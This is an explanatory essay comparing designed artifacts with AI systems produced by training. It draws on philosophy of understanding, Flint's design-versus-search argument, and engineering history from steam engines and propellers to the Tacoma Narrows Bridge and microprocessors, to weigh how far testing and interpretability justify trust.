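# Designing a system and understanding it: engineering practice and AI built by search

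## Designing, searching and understanding

Design and search are two ways of making something that works. A designer assembles parts whose behaviour the designer can describe, and can give reasons for the arrangement. People make houses, air conditioners and most computer programs this way. Someone who uses search defines a measure of success, then runs a process that tries many candidates, or adjusts one candidate step by step, until something scores well. Animal breeders have long worked in roughly this way, and natural selection does so without anyone directing it. Since the 2010s, engineers have made the leading AI systems by a kind of search called training.

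People who design a system know different things about it from people who build one by search. A bridge designer can usually say what a given girder is for. The engineers who train a language model (a program that produces text, such as the one behind ChatGPT) cannot say what most of the numbers inside it are for, although they made the model and can read all of them. This gives some practical importance to the old philosophical question of whether making a thing shows that you understand it.

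### Whether makers know what they make

The best-known "yes" came from Giambattista Vico (1668–1744), who taught rhetoric at the University of Naples. In a book of 1710, he claimed that the ancient Italians had treated *verum*, the true, and *factum*, the made, as interchangeable. He was arguing against René Descartes, who held that clear and distinct ideas were the source of truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giambattista Vico*, Vico reasoned that the standard of truth about a thing is to have made it. Because the mind does not make itself in getting to know itself, he argued, it does not know how it came to be as it is, however clear its ideas may feel, and so Descartes' starting point fails.

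Vico concluded that only God knows nature, having made it, while people can know mathematics, law and history, which are human work. The idea that only a creator fully understands a creation goes back at least to Augustine in the fifth century, according to the reference article *The New Science of Giambattista Vico*. In the translation that Dawson, Dupuis and Wilson use for their course on building LEGO robots (*From Bricks to Brains*, 2010), Vico wrote that to know is "to put together the elements of things". That wording narrows the claim a good deal. Someone who puts elements together knows what went in and where, but a breeder who produces a faster greyhound has also made something, in an ordinary sense, without putting any elements together. Even law, one of Vico's favourite examples, fits awkwardly, since laws and customs build up over centuries through people who mostly never see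 the whole.

The physicist Richard Feynman left a shorter version on his last blackboard at Caltech before his death in 1988: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." The biologist Christina Agapakis wrote in Scientific American's *Feynman on Biology* that synthetic biologists, who engineer living cells, quote this line of his more than any other, though physics is better known for creating equations than objects. The philosopher Fred Dretske defended much the same idea in *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works* (2000), first published in 1994, but admitted that he could not pin down the sense of the words in which his title is true. A person can understand a device and still be unable to build one because the materials are missing or too expensive, or because building it is illegal. Dretske's son, on the other hand, once assembled a television set from a kit by carefully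 following the manual, without learning how television works.

Feynman and Dretske claimed less than Vico did. They held only that whoever understands a thing could, in some suitable sense, make one. Dretske expressly said he was not suggesting the converse, that whoever makes a thing understands it. So a company that builds an AI system it cannot explain is no counterexample to Feynman's line, but the line also gives no reason to think the company understands its product.

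Robert Mackenzie Beverley flatly stated the idea that a maker need not understand what it makes, though he found it absurd. In *The Darwinian theory of the transmutation of species*, published anonymously in 1867, he complained that Darwin had replaced absolute wisdom with "Absolute Ignorance" as the craftsman of living things. On Darwin's theory, he objected, one can produce a flawless machine and yet "it is not requisite to know how to make it". Beverley thought this refuted the theory. The philosopher Daniel Dennett quoted the passage in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), agreed that it summed up Darwin's idea, and said that Darwin was right.

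Dennett found the same inversion in computing. Computers used to be people, many of them women with mathematics degrees, who did long calculations. In 1936 Alan Turing modelled his machine on such a clerk and split each step of the work into simpler steps, until none of them required any knowledge of arithmetic. For example, if a clerk would have trouble telling 99999999999 from 9999999999, the machine can compare the digits a few at a time. Such a machine adds correctly, though no part of it understands addition. In *'A Perfect and Beautiful Machine'*, a 2012 essay for The Atlantic, Dennett called what Darwin and Turing had discovered "competence without comprehension".

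The phrase covers two different situations. In the first, the thing produced lacks comprehension, as when a cuckoo chick pushes its host's eggs out of the nest without understanding why this benefits a cuckoo. In the second, the process that produces it lacks comprehension, as natural selection did in producing the chick. Turing's machine resembles the chick, but Turing understood what he was building. Dennett raised the objection that the understanding may merely have moved to the programmer. He answered that a machine can also alter its own rules, as Turing saw in 1950 when he wrote about machines that learn, and can leave its original designer far behind. The makers of modern AI took that route and gave up some of the comprehension that Turing had.

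Dennett gives the example of the caddis fly larva, which builds a sieve to strain food from water. There are good reasons for the sieve's features, much like the reasons for the features of a lobster trap. Trap-makers knew most of their reasons and passed them on. Nobody ever had the reasons for the sieve in mind, but a biologist can still work them out. If Dennett is right, there can be a good explanation of why a thing works that no maker ever knew, and somebody may find it later.

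In his book *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined simple vehicles with sensors wired to motors, whose movements a spectator would be tempted to describe as aggression or love. From these he drew what he called the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. The web page *Braitenberg Vehicles* explains that it is far more difficult to guess a structure from watching its behaviour than to create a structure that produces that behaviour. Braitenberg also thought that people who analyse a mechanism tend to overestimate its complexity.

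Dawson and colleagues describe a case in which this seems to have happened. Crickets walk towards the song of other crickets, and the standard view was that a cricket first recognises the song and then works out where it comes from. In 2000 Barbara Webb and her colleague Scutt built a robot with only four model neurons. Two received sound, one from each side, and two turned the robot. Each sound neuron excited the turning neuron on its own side and inhibited the other one. The robot found the song, did worse when the experimenters changed the spacing of the syllables, meandered when the song came from above, and could pick one song out of several. The timing of the four neurons was enough to produce this behaviour, which looks very much like the work of a song-recogniser, although the robot had none. This result shows that much of the evidence for the more complicated mechanism was weak,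 though it does not prove that real crickets work the same way as the robot.

Even with toys, though, builders cannot always predict what their creations will do. A student in a robot course built two LEGO vehicles on Braitenberg's plan and mounted a light on the back of one so that the other would follow it in a convoy. It never did, even after she built brighter lights. The robots did something more complicated instead, which she didn't notice until an onlooker pointed it out. Under Braitenberg's law, moreover, inventors have an advantage only when they invent the structure themselves. Someone who specifies the behaviour and lets a search find the structure has to analyse that structure like anyone else.

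### Five kinds of understanding

Part of this disagreement is about a word. The engineer Louis Bucciarelli proposed, as Surfing Complexity's *active knowledge* (2023) reports, that "knowing how something works" should mean knowing how to work it. On that reading nearly everybody knows how a telephone works. On Dretske's reading very few people do. It is easier to drop the single word and separate five abilities, each of which a person can have to a greater or lesser degree:

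1. Making: being able to produce a working example.
2. Predicting: being able to tell in advance what the thing will do, including in conditions that nobody has tried.
3. Changing: being able to alter it on purpose, so that it does some particular thing differently and the rest still works.
4. Describing the parts: being able to say what each part does.
5. Explaining the arrangement: being able to say why these parts, put together in this way, produce the result.

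The kit television shows that a person can have some of these abilities without the others. Suppose it is an old set with a picture tube, in which a beam of electrons sweeps across the screen line by line. The boy who assembled it can make a television if somebody else supplies the parts and the manual. His grandmother has never held a soldering iron, but she can predict the set's behaviour well because she knows what every knob does and which channel comes in badly. A neighbour has found that turning a certain screw at the back stretches the picture, and can correct a squashed one without knowing what the screw adjusts. The repairer can describe the parts: one selects the channel, another amplifies the sound, and the coils bend the beam.

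Even someone who can repair a television may not know why its parts together produce a picture. The broadcaster sends the brightness of one spot at a time, in a fixed order, along with timing pulses. The set uses these pulses to keep its beam in step with the broadcast, so that each spot appears in the right place. A physics teacher might understand this well and still be very bad at building a television.

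The grandmother predicts from experience, which takes little effort and is mostly good enough, but her predictions hold only while conditions stay roughly the same. If the broadcaster starts sending more lines per picture, her experience won't help, while the physics teacher can predict that the old set will fall out of step with the signal. This is a large part of why people who only want a thing to work should care about its parts and how they are arranged.

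Understanding can also be spread across many people. Hundreds of engineers may design a car together, and their firm can have all five abilities even if no single employee does.

### What a neural network is and how training sets its weights

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it. It consists of simple units, which engineers call neurons after a loose resemblance to brain cells. Each neuron receives some numbers and multiplies each of them by a number of its own, a weight. It adds up the results and applies a fixed rule, for instance replacing anything below zero with zero. For a neuron with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the sum looks like this:

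output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here b is another adjustable number, usually counted among the weights. The output then goes to other neurons as an input. Engineers arrange the neurons in layers. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of every dot in a photograph, and the last gives the answer, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. Language models start from numbers that stand for pieces of text, and they also use other operations, which are plain arithmetic too. If two networks have the same shape, only their weights can make one recognise cats and the other output noise. The largest networks have up to trillions of weights.

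Nobody knows how to pick such weights by hand. Training begins with random ones and improves them. Take a single neuron with the inputs 2 and 1, the weights 0.5 and −0.3, and b fixed at zero. Its output is 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.7. Suppose that the right answer for this example is 1. The output is off by 0.3, and the squared error, a common measure, is 0.09. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the rate at which the error would rise if that weight rose slightly. In this case the rates are −1.2 and −0.6, so raising either weight would help, and raising the one with the larger input would help twice as much. The training program changes both a little:

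new weight = old weight − step size × rate at which the error rises with that weight

With a step size of 0.05, the weights become 0.56 and −0.27. The output is now 0.85, and the squared error has dropped to 0.0225. The program then moves to the next example. Engineers call this procedure gradient descent. A big training run repeats it over an enormous number of examples, adjusting all the weights at once. For a language model, each example is a stretch of text, and the right answer is whatever piece of a word came next. In later stages, the program often raises a reward, such as a score for solving a mathematics problem, instead of lowering an error, but it still moves the weights in small steps.

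The builders choose the architecture (the number of neurons and the pattern of connections between them), the data, the objective (the error that training will reduce or the reward it will increase), and settings such as the step size. All of this is ordinary design, and engineers can give reasons for most of it, though sometimes the only reason is that a choice worked before.

The builders do not choose any individual weight. They do not decide that a certain neuron will respond to fur, or what method the network will use to add two numbers, or whether it will have a method at all rather than a collection of special cases. They can print out every weight and replay every multiplication, so they have a complete description of the network as arithmetic, but at first they have no other description. Training lets them make the network, but they have to study it afterwards to understand anything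 else about it.

### Flint's account of design and search

Alex Flint's *Search versus design* (2020) gives a general explanation of why design and search leave a system's makers in such different positions. In Flint's model, design alternates between two activities, construction and factorization. Construction is building something from the materials at hand. Factorization is reorganising what one has built into pieces that can be described briefly, so that one can stop thinking about their insides.

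Someone building a shed can treat a length of timber as something that bears weight, can be cut, and does not bend, without knowing how the sawmill produced it. A programmer using a database thinks of adding a row to a table and getting the same row back. "Row" and "table" are what Flint calls a helpful story, though they do not describe where the bits sit in the computer's memory. A helpful story describes a thing in a way that is both simple and accurate. Simple means easy for people to understand, not necessarily short. People cope well with complicated ideas that resemble something they already know, but struggle with some very compact ideas in abstract algebra. A story is accurate if people can treat the thing as no more complicated than the story without being harmed or surprised.

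A thing together with its helpful story is an abstraction layer. Flint then defines a comprehensible artifact as an abstraction layer made of parts that are themselves comprehensible artifacts, joined by only a limited amount of "glue". The limit lets a person check any level of the artifact while holding no more than a fixed amount in mind. A car meets this definition, as do its engine and the engine's own parts, but a tree does not, even after centuries of botany. A network that distinguishes cats from dogs partly meets it. The network has a helpful story on the outside (a picture goes in, a label comes out), so other programs can use it as a building block, but as far as anybody could tell in 2020, its insides did not divide into parts with stories of their own.

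Designers can get the balance wrong in either direction. Too much construction produces a program in which nobody can find anything, like a house where electricians have kept adding cables and never removed one. Too much factorization produces an elaborate plan for a problem that nobody yet understands, since designers learn how their materials behave through building. Flint kept notes while writing a small program, about five hours of work over three days, and one episode illustrates the loop. A remote service kept returning an error code that conventionally means "access forbidden". Flint assumed there was a problem with logging in and spent some time on that before discovering that the service sent the same code when a project did not exist yet. Running the program exposed the mistake, and Flint corrected the explanation along with the code. One programmer's diary of one easy project is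 thin evidence for a theory of design, but most people who have written software will recognise the experience.

Flint describes search as construction with no factorization. The training program evaluates the network, moves the weights a little, and evaluates again, and nothing in this loop depends on whether a person could describe the pieces. Flint argues that the result will be a tangle because the vast majority of possible computer programs that run are a mess, and very few would be acceptable to a software company. Well-organised networks are presumably just as rare among possible networks. Even if training started from one of them, nearly every step would lead away from it unless somebody had deliberately added a pressure to stay, as some researchers have since tried to do.

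This argument is suggestive but settles little, because training does not pick at random among the networks that work. If tidy arrangements are easier to reach by small steps, or work better on new examples, training could favour them even if nobody designed it to. Flint concedes something similar for biology: trees and bodies do have subsystems, presumably because a genome can hold only so much information. Flint would reply that having subsystems is not enough to make a system understandable, since biologists are still working to understand trees. Researchers would have to examine the insides of trained networks to find out whether they resemble cars or trees, or are even harder to understand than trees.

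The sorting example shows why Flint thinks it matters. Suppose someone who has never heard of any sorting method needs a program that puts whole numbers in order, and lives depend on its never making a mistake. They could write a program from scratch or train a network. The conditions for training are nearly ideal, because the right answer is always clear, examples are easy to generate in unlimited numbers, and the kind of input is known in advance. If the network then passes every test, is it safe to use?

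Flint would be very uneasy, with reason. There are 10²⁰ lists of ten whole numbers between 0 and 99. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about three thousand years, and these are only short lists of small numbers. Any set of tests has a longest list and a largest number, and it gives no direct evidence about longer lists or larger numbers.

Reasoning about how the parts of a designed program work can show that it is correct for infinitely many inputs that nobody will ever test. For example, a common method for sorting a list of numbers goes from left to right and inserts each number into its proper place among those already handled. After every step, the handled part is one number longer and still in order, so by the end the whole list is in order, however long it is.

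If asked to vouch for the network, which nobody designed, Flint would try to reach the same position by recovering a design by hand. Flint would look at the operations and weights in each layer, run examples through and watch each number, and write down fragments of a program for larger and larger pieces of the network. Finally, Flint would check whether the resulting program is a correct sorting method, perhaps using formal verification.

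The example requires the network to be right every time. Hardly any real system has to meet that standard, and a sensible engineer would avoid building one in which a single sorting error kills people. If a task tolerates occasional mistakes, several million successful tests on the sort of lists that will actually come up are a very good reason to trust the network, and a better one than most people have for trusting a human clerk. Flint's worry is strongest when some property must hold without exception or when the system will meet conditions unlike those in the tests. Both situations are real concerns for powerful AI systems, which are what Flint had in mind.

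Two claims in the essay are definite enough to check against cases. One, the decomposition claim, is that search yields things that people cannot divide into parts with simple and accurate descriptions. Flint sometimes makes a weaker claim, that trained networks do not consist of abstraction layers nearly as much as designed things do. Completely decomposing a single trained network into such parts would refute the strong version, but it would cast doubt on the weaker one only if people did it regularly and with large networks.

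The testing claim is that black-box testing, which means judging a system only by its outputs on chosen inputs, justifies trust in simple things but not in sophisticated ones. Flint points to aviation, where the American regulator approves a new aircraft based on both test flights and the manufacturer's account of each subsystem and how it works. Medicine looks like a counterexample, because doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out its main mechanism, and the human body is not simple. A defender can answer that bodies are much alike, that next year's patients will resemble last year's, and that a bad reaction usually harms one person at a time. That answer is fair, but it changes the claim, because how far testing justifies trust then depends less on how complicated a thing is than on how closely its future use will resemble the tests and how much harm a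 failure would do.

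## Steam engines, propellers and bridges built before their theory

Engineers have often relied on past trials because nobody yet had a theory of why their machines worked. Walter Vincenti, who ran one of America's first large supersonic wind tunnels before he turned to the history of engineering, said in a 1997 interview, Invention & Technology's *What Engineers Know*, that it is hard to find cases in which a finished theory came first. He gave the steam engine as an example of the usual order, in which the machine came before the theory.

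### Steam before thermodynamics

Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, built his first successful engine near Dudley in 1712 to pump water out of a mine. Steam from a boiler filled a cylinder under a piston. A jet of cold water condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. The piston hung from one end of a rocking beam, so the other end rose and lifted the pump rods. Newcomen could have explained what each part did and roughly why the engine worked, since seventeenth-century experimenters had shown that air has weight. He did not know what heat was, or how much work a given amount of it could yield. His engines turned about 0.5 per cent of the coal's heat into pumping.

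John Smeaton, a civil engineer, improved the steam engine by measuring its performance. In 1769 he compared engines around Newcastle and found that the best did more than twice as much work as the worst on the same amount of coal. He then built a small engine at home, got it running well, and changed one thing at a time, noting how each change affected the amount of coal it burned. The full-sized engine he built in 1772 was nearly twice as efficient as the average. It had better proportions and a more accurately bored cylinder, but it used no new principle.

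James Watt, an instrument maker, got further because he found out where the heat was going. While repairing a model Newcomen engine for the University of Glasgow in the winter of 1763–64, he noticed that each stroke used several times as much steam as the cylinder could hold. The jet of cold water that condensed the steam also chilled the cylinder, so the next charge of steam had to reheat the metal before it could fill the cylinder. In 1765 he solved this by condensing the steam in a separate cold vessel, so that the cylinder stayed hot. He needed some science for this, including measurements of how much heat steam gives up when it condenses, but no general theory of engines.

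Engineers of the time compared engines by their "duty", the pounds of water an engine could raise one foot on a bushel of coal. A bushel weighed about 84 pounds, and burning that much good coal releases about 900 million foot-pounds of energy. The percentages below are duty as a share of that energy.

| Engine | Duty (million foot-pounds) | Share of the coal's heat turned into work |
|---|---|---|
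| Typical Newcomen engine, 1769 | 5.5 | 0.6% |
| Smeaton's improved engine, 1772 | 9.5 | 1% |
| Watt's engine, from the late 1770s | about 20 | 2% |
| Average Cornish pumping engine, 1830 | 43 | 5% |

The Cornish engineers used steam at higher pressure and compared their results in a monthly report. By 1830 Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, had published the beginnings of a theory, but hardly anyone had read it.

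Carnot asked in 1824 whether the improvement had a limit. He imagined an engine with no waste at all, which could also run backwards, using work to carry heat from a cold place to a hot one. Suppose that some other engine could get more work than this one out of the same heat. It could then drive the reversible engine backwards, return all the heat to where it came from, and have work left over, again and again, for nothing. Carnot took that to be impossible. So no engine can beat the reversible one, whether it runs on steam, air or alcohol, and the limit depends only on the two temperatures between which the engine works. Carnot still believed that heat was a fluid that passed through the engine undiminished. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, corrected this around 1850, and the result in its modern form is:

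highest possible efficiency = 1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

Both temperatures are measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100°C (373 degrees above absolute zero) and a condenser at 40°C (313), the limit is 16 per cent. Watt's engines were far below this and could still be improved, but even a perfect engine of his kind would have wasted five-sixths of the heat. Steam at 180°C raises the limit to 31 per cent. The theory explained why high pressure had worked well in Cornwall, since steam at higher pressure is hotter, and it gave inventors reason not to expect much from replacing steam with another vapour. It also helped people design new kinds of engine. Rudolf Diesel began from Carnot's reasoning in the 1890s, and although he had to give up his original cycle as impractical, his engine of 1897 reached about 26 per cent.

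### How Durand and Lesley mapped the propeller

Propeller designers in the First World War had a theory that treated each slice of a blade as a small wing and added up the forces, but they could not rely on its numbers. *Comparison of model propeller tests with airfoil theory* described the corrections it needed as "far from satisfactory". William Durand and Everett Lesley, engineers at Stanford University, therefore tested propellers. They tested 125 between 1916 and 1926 on a government contract worth $4,000, according to Painter's *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (2023). Vincenti used these tests as a case study in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). He called their method parameter variation, which means changing a device's features and operating conditions step by step and recording how it performs.

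Durand's *Experimental Research on Air Propellers* describes 48 propellers, one for every combination of five features: three pitch ratios (0.5, 0.7 and 0.9), two ways of distributing the pitch along the blade, two blade widths, two outlines (nearly straight or tapering) and two cross-sections (with a flat or a hollowed driving face). A propeller's pitch is the distance it would advance in one turn if it moved through the air like a screw through wood, and the pitch ratio is that distance divided by the propeller's diameter. Each propeller was three feet across, and the makers carved it by hand from sugar pine, checking the blades against templates.

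A fan drew air through a nearly airtight room in a stream five and a half feet wide, usually at about 30 or 40 miles per hour. A motor turned the model propeller at various speeds, and for each speed the experimenters recorded the wind speed, the revolutions, the density of the air, the thrust (how hard the propeller pulled) and the torque (how hard the motor twisted the shaft). The shaft was free to slide forward, so they could measure the thrust with a balance. They found the torque from the twist of a spring in the drive shaft. They couldn't read the twist directly while the spring was spinning, so they moved an electrical brush around it until they heard a click in a telephone receiver, which meant that the contacts at both ends of the spring were meeting their brushes at the same instant.

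A table of thrusts for three-foot propellers would have been of little use to someone designing an eight-foot one. Durand dealt with this by plotting his results against the ratio V/ND, where V is the forward speed, N the number of turns per second and D the diameter. This is the number of diameters that the propeller advances in one turn. If two propellers have the same shape and the same V/ND, their blades meet the air at the same angles, whatever their size. Durand also assumed that the forces grow in proportion to the density of the air, the square of the speed and the square of the diameter. Dividing these out leaves numbers that should be the same for the model and the full-sized propeller:

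thrust coefficient = thrust / (density × V² × D²)

torque coefficient = torque / (density × V² × D³)

efficiency = (thrust × V) / (2π × N × torque)

The last line is the useful power divided by the power the engine supplies. To check the assumption, the experimenters tested four propellers of the same shape, with diameters of 30, 36, 42 and 48 inches. The results for three of them fell on one smooth curve. Those for the 36-inch propeller lay slightly above it, and Durand attributed this to a small error in the propeller's shape.

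In Durand's worked example, a designer wants to know how an eight-foot propeller shaped like model No. 1 will behave at 72 miles per hour, turning 1,200 times a minute, at an altitude of 3,000 feet. The speed is 105.6 feet per second and the propeller turns 20 times a second, so V/ND = 105.6 / (20 × 8) = 0.66. At 0.66, the chart gives a thrust coefficient of 0.00685 in Durand's units. The air at that height weighs 0.071 pounds per cubic foot, so the thrust is 0.00685 × 0.071 × 105.6² × 8², or 347 pounds. The same method gives a torque of 393 pound-feet. The propeller will need about 90 horsepower and turn 74 per cent of it into forward motion. If the engine cannot supply 90 horsepower at that speed, the designer tries another shape or diameter.

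Designers usually started with the engine and the aeroplane and needed a propeller to suit both. *The Application of Propeller Test Data to Design and Performance Calculations* replotted the results for six of Durand's propellers so that designers could read off the right pitch and diameter directly. Aircraft engineers used the Stanford data for many years, according to Painter.

Flight tests also supported the charts. In the summer of 1924 Lesley supervised flights with five full-sized propellers on a biplane in Virginia, while Durand tested models of them at Stanford. Durand and Lesley (1926), in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight with Wind Tunnel Model*, found that the efficiencies agreed closely, but that thrust and power were 6 to 10 per cent higher in flight than expected from the model tests. The engine lost about 3.5 per cent of its power between the calibrations before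 and after the flights, so the last few per cent of that difference are uncertain.

With the charts, an engineer could predict how a propeller would perform and change its performance deliberately, without having to explain why one outline did better than another. The same data later helped improve the explanation. *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* used the data to examine whether the accepted physical account of propeller action was sound.

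Parameter variation resembles search because both involve trying many candidates and measuring how well they do. Vincenti borrowed the psychologist Donald Campbell's phrase "blind variation and selective retention" for work of this kind, where "blind" means only that nobody can foresee the outcome. But Durand chose every dimension of every propeller and kept the results of the bad ones, which were as useful as the good ones for showing how dimensions affected performance. A training program changes the weights without leaving a record of what each change was good for.

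Even a careful chart is reliable only within limits, and these can be difficult to see from the chart itself. Suppose the designer in Durand's example doubles both the flying speed and the propeller's speed of rotation. V/ND is still 0.66, so the chart still gives an efficiency of 74 per cent. But the blade tips are now moving at more than 1,000 feet per second, close to the speed of sound, where the airflow changes and the efficiency drops. Durand's models never turned nearly fast enough to reveal this, and his coefficients do not include the speed of sound.

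### The bridge at Tacoma Narrows

Bridge builders also worked ahead of theory. In the 1840s Robert Stephenson needed to carry a railway over the Menai Strait in Wales. Engineers thought a suspension bridge too flexible for trains, and an arch would have obstructed the masts of Royal Navy ships. Stephenson decided to run the trains through two iron tubes with unsupported spans of 450 feet. No theory covered such tubes, so he and his colleagues William Fairbairn and Eaton Hodgkinson tested them. They found that the main danger was that the thin plates along the top would buckle. The finished Britannia Bridge used more iron than it needed and was rarely copied, but Vincenti told Invention & Technology that engineers applied what its builders had learned to cranes, ships and eventually aircraft.

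The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had more theory than Stephenson. Their theory described how a suspension bridge shares its load between the cables and the deck. In a long, heavy bridge, the weight hanging on the cables resists any change in their shape, so the deck needs less stiffness. Leon Moisseiff, a leading bridge engineer, had helped extend the theory to the sideways push of a steady wind. For about thirty years, designers had used the theory to build longer and more slender bridges, and these had stood.

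At Tacoma, Moisseiff replaced the 25-foot-deep trusses of an earlier plan with solid girders only 8 feet deep, which were much cheaper. The main span was 2,800 feet long and 39 feet wide, making it 350 times as long as it was deep and 72 times as long as it was wide. The same ratios for the Golden Gate Bridge, finished in 1937, are 168 and 47. The design was safe according to the theory, and the deck could withstand the steady push of winds far stronger than the one that destroyed it.

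The bridge opened on 1 July 1940. On 7 November, in a wind of about 42 miles per hour, the deck began to twist, and after about an hour the main span fell into the water. Many textbooks have described this as resonance, as when someone pushes a swing in time with its motion. In fact the wind had no matching rhythm, and the twisting deck drew the energy out of a steady wind by itself. As the deck tilted, it changed the airflow around it, and the altered forces pushed the deck further in the direction in which it was already moving. In simplified form:

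I × angular acceleration + (c − w) × angular velocity + k × angle = 0

Here I is the deck's resistance to being set turning, k its stiffness, c the friction that normally makes a swing die away, and w the push that the moving deck gets from the wind. If the wind is fast enough for w to exceed c, every swing is larger than the one before. Engineers call this flutter, and aircraft designers already knew it from wings and tails. A steady-wind calculation includes the load and the stiffness but no term for motion, so the bridge's designers could have doubled the wind in theirs without finding the problem.

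Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, and builders had responded by making decks heavier and stiffer. By the 1930s, however, few designers thought those light old bridges were very relevant to their own designs. The Tacoma bridge had bounced so visibly since its construction that people called it Galloping Gertie. Frederick Farquharson, a professor at the University of Washington, was already testing models of it when he proposed, five days before the collapse, cutting holes in the girders or fitting curved plates to guide the air around them.

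After the collapse, wind-tunnel tests became a routine part of designing long bridges. The replacement bridge, which opened in 1950, had open trusses 33 feet deep and gratings in the roadway to let air through. Later engineers, notably Robert Scanlan from the 1970s, worked out how to move a short piece of model deck in a wind tunnel, measure the resulting forces, and use them to calculate the wind speed at which a whole bridge would begin to flutter. As with the propellers, engineers used theory to decide what to measure and got the numbers from tests. Once they knew the mechanism, they did not always need heavy decks. The Severn Bridge between England and Wales, which opened in 1966 and still stands, is 324 times as long as it is deep, nearly as slender as the first Tacoma bridge, but its deck has a streamlined shape.

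### How far tests can carry trust

Tests and a safety margin can largely replace a theory within the range of conditions people have tried, but they can fail badly outside it, and the test results may not show where that range ends. A safety margin helps when a danger the designer has considered turns out to be greater than expected. A rope five times as strong as needed will hold a heavier load than planned, but the extra strength will not help much if someone spills acid on it.

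Flint argues in *Search versus design* that black-box testing is adequate for simple things but not for sophisticated ones. Durand's propellers fit this distinction badly. The blades looked simple, but nobody could accurately calculate the airflow around them, and designers were right to rely on measured thrust and torque anyway. Flint also holds that people can come to trust a designed thing by reading descriptions of its parts. But any competent engineer could have said what the cables, towers and girders of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge were for, and those descriptions left out the effect of the moving deck on the air.

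A theory can omit an important factor as easily as a series of tests can. Vincenti (2001), in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, describes an example from his own research in the late 1940s. A new theory predicted that a triangular wing flying faster than sound would have less drag if its thickest part were moved forward. His group tested two such wings and found the opposite. The theory ignored friction, which is greater where the airflow is rough. When the group coated the wings with a slowly drying liquid, they saw that air flowed smoothly over only about a quarter of the wing that was supposed to have less drag, compared with three-quarters of the other.

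Flint's argument is stronger on what it takes to know that a new case resembles the old ones. Durand could state his range because he knew that the shape of the blade and the ratio V/ND mattered, and he had checked that size mattered little. This knowledge was already a piece of theory. A designer who wanted a pitch ratio of 0.8 knew that it lay between two tested values. Anyone who relies on tests needs at least this much understanding, though it is far less than a full account of how the thing works.

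### Whether ignorance of AI is unprecedented

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own AI systems work. He called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

People built steam engines for more than a century before anyone could say what limited them, so Amodei's claim is wrong if it means that engineers normally have the theory first. But he is mainly comparing AI with ordinary software, where a character in a video game speaks a line because a programmer put it there. He wrote that when an AI model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose certain words over others.

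The older builders understood the parts of their machines much better than AI developers understand the parts of a language model. Newcomen knew what every valve was for. Watt could reduce the waste of steam because he knew that the cylinder both drove the piston and condensed the steam, and he saw that the condensing could be done elsewhere. If a language model invents quotations, its developers usually cannot find and change the part responsible. They train the model further, then check whether the fault has gone and whether anything else has changed. Systems too large for any one person to know pose a different problem, because each part has at least someone who can explain it.

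AI developers know more than Newcomen or Durand did in one respect, because they can replay every step of a network's arithmetic, though they mostly cannot say what its parts are for. Newcomen had no correct account of heat, and Durand could not calculate the flow over a propeller blade.

That is unusual for a machine, but not for technology more broadly. Brewers used yeast for thousands of years without knowing it was alive. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still disagree about how they work. Amodei compares training a model to growing a plant or a colony of bacteria, where people set the conditions but cannot predict the exact result. He also lists economies and the development of the brain among things people understand in principle but not in detail. His claim is about right for machines, but too strong for everything else people make or grow.

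The brewers' example is less reassuring when applied to AI, because brewers mostly want yeast to do what it did last year, while AI companies release new models every few months and people keep finding new uses for them. No one has a short list of quantities, like Durand's, for checking whether a new request falls within the tested range. Amodei points out that developers can discover a "jailbreak", a wording that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, only by chance or by searching for it.

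Engineers have mostly dealt with such surprises by trying something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* accepts that this method works well in most fields but argues that the worst dangers of AI lie in the cases where it fails. The method worked after Tacoma Narrows because the failure was obvious, it destroyed one bridge and killed nobody, and engineers had ten years to build a better one.

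## The microprocessor, known to its makers and opaque to outside analysis

Nobody could explain every part of a modern microprocessor, the chip that carries out a computer's instructions, the way Newcomen could have explained every valve in his engine. A good laptop processor has some 20 billion transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and looking at them all at one per second would take more than six hundred years. Even so, the engineers who make processors understand them very well as a group and can usually trace a fault to its cause.

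### How engineers divide up a chip

Engineers build a microprocessor in layers. At the bottom, a transistor passes or blocks a current depending on the voltage at its control terminal. A few transistors make a logic gate, such as a NAND gate, which outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 1. Several gates make a one-bit adder, which adds binary digits and passes on a carry, and eight of these in a row add two eight-digit binary numbers. This larger adder is part of a block that does arithmetic. Other blocks hold numbers (the registers) or turn each instruction into signals that switch the rest on and off (the decoder). At the top is the instruction set, which lists the commands the chip carries out, such as "add these two numbers", and defines exactly what each one does.

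Each layer has its own experts. A specialist in transistors may know little about decoders, and many programmers could not draw a NAND gate. They rely on a description of the layer below, which makes that layer an abstraction layer in Flint's sense. But someone at each level, down to the silicon, can explain why an addition came out as it did.

A microprocessor has billions of transistors, too many to place by hand, so engineers describe what each block must do in a language that looks much like a programming language. One program translates this text into gates, and others try huge numbers of positions for the gates and routes for the wires, looking for a compact and fast arrangement. This is a kind of search, and an engineer often can't say why a particular gate ended up in a particular corner. That does little harm, because the engineers decided beforehand what every block must compute,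 and other programs check that the finished gates compute it. The builders of a neural network have no such specification for its parts.

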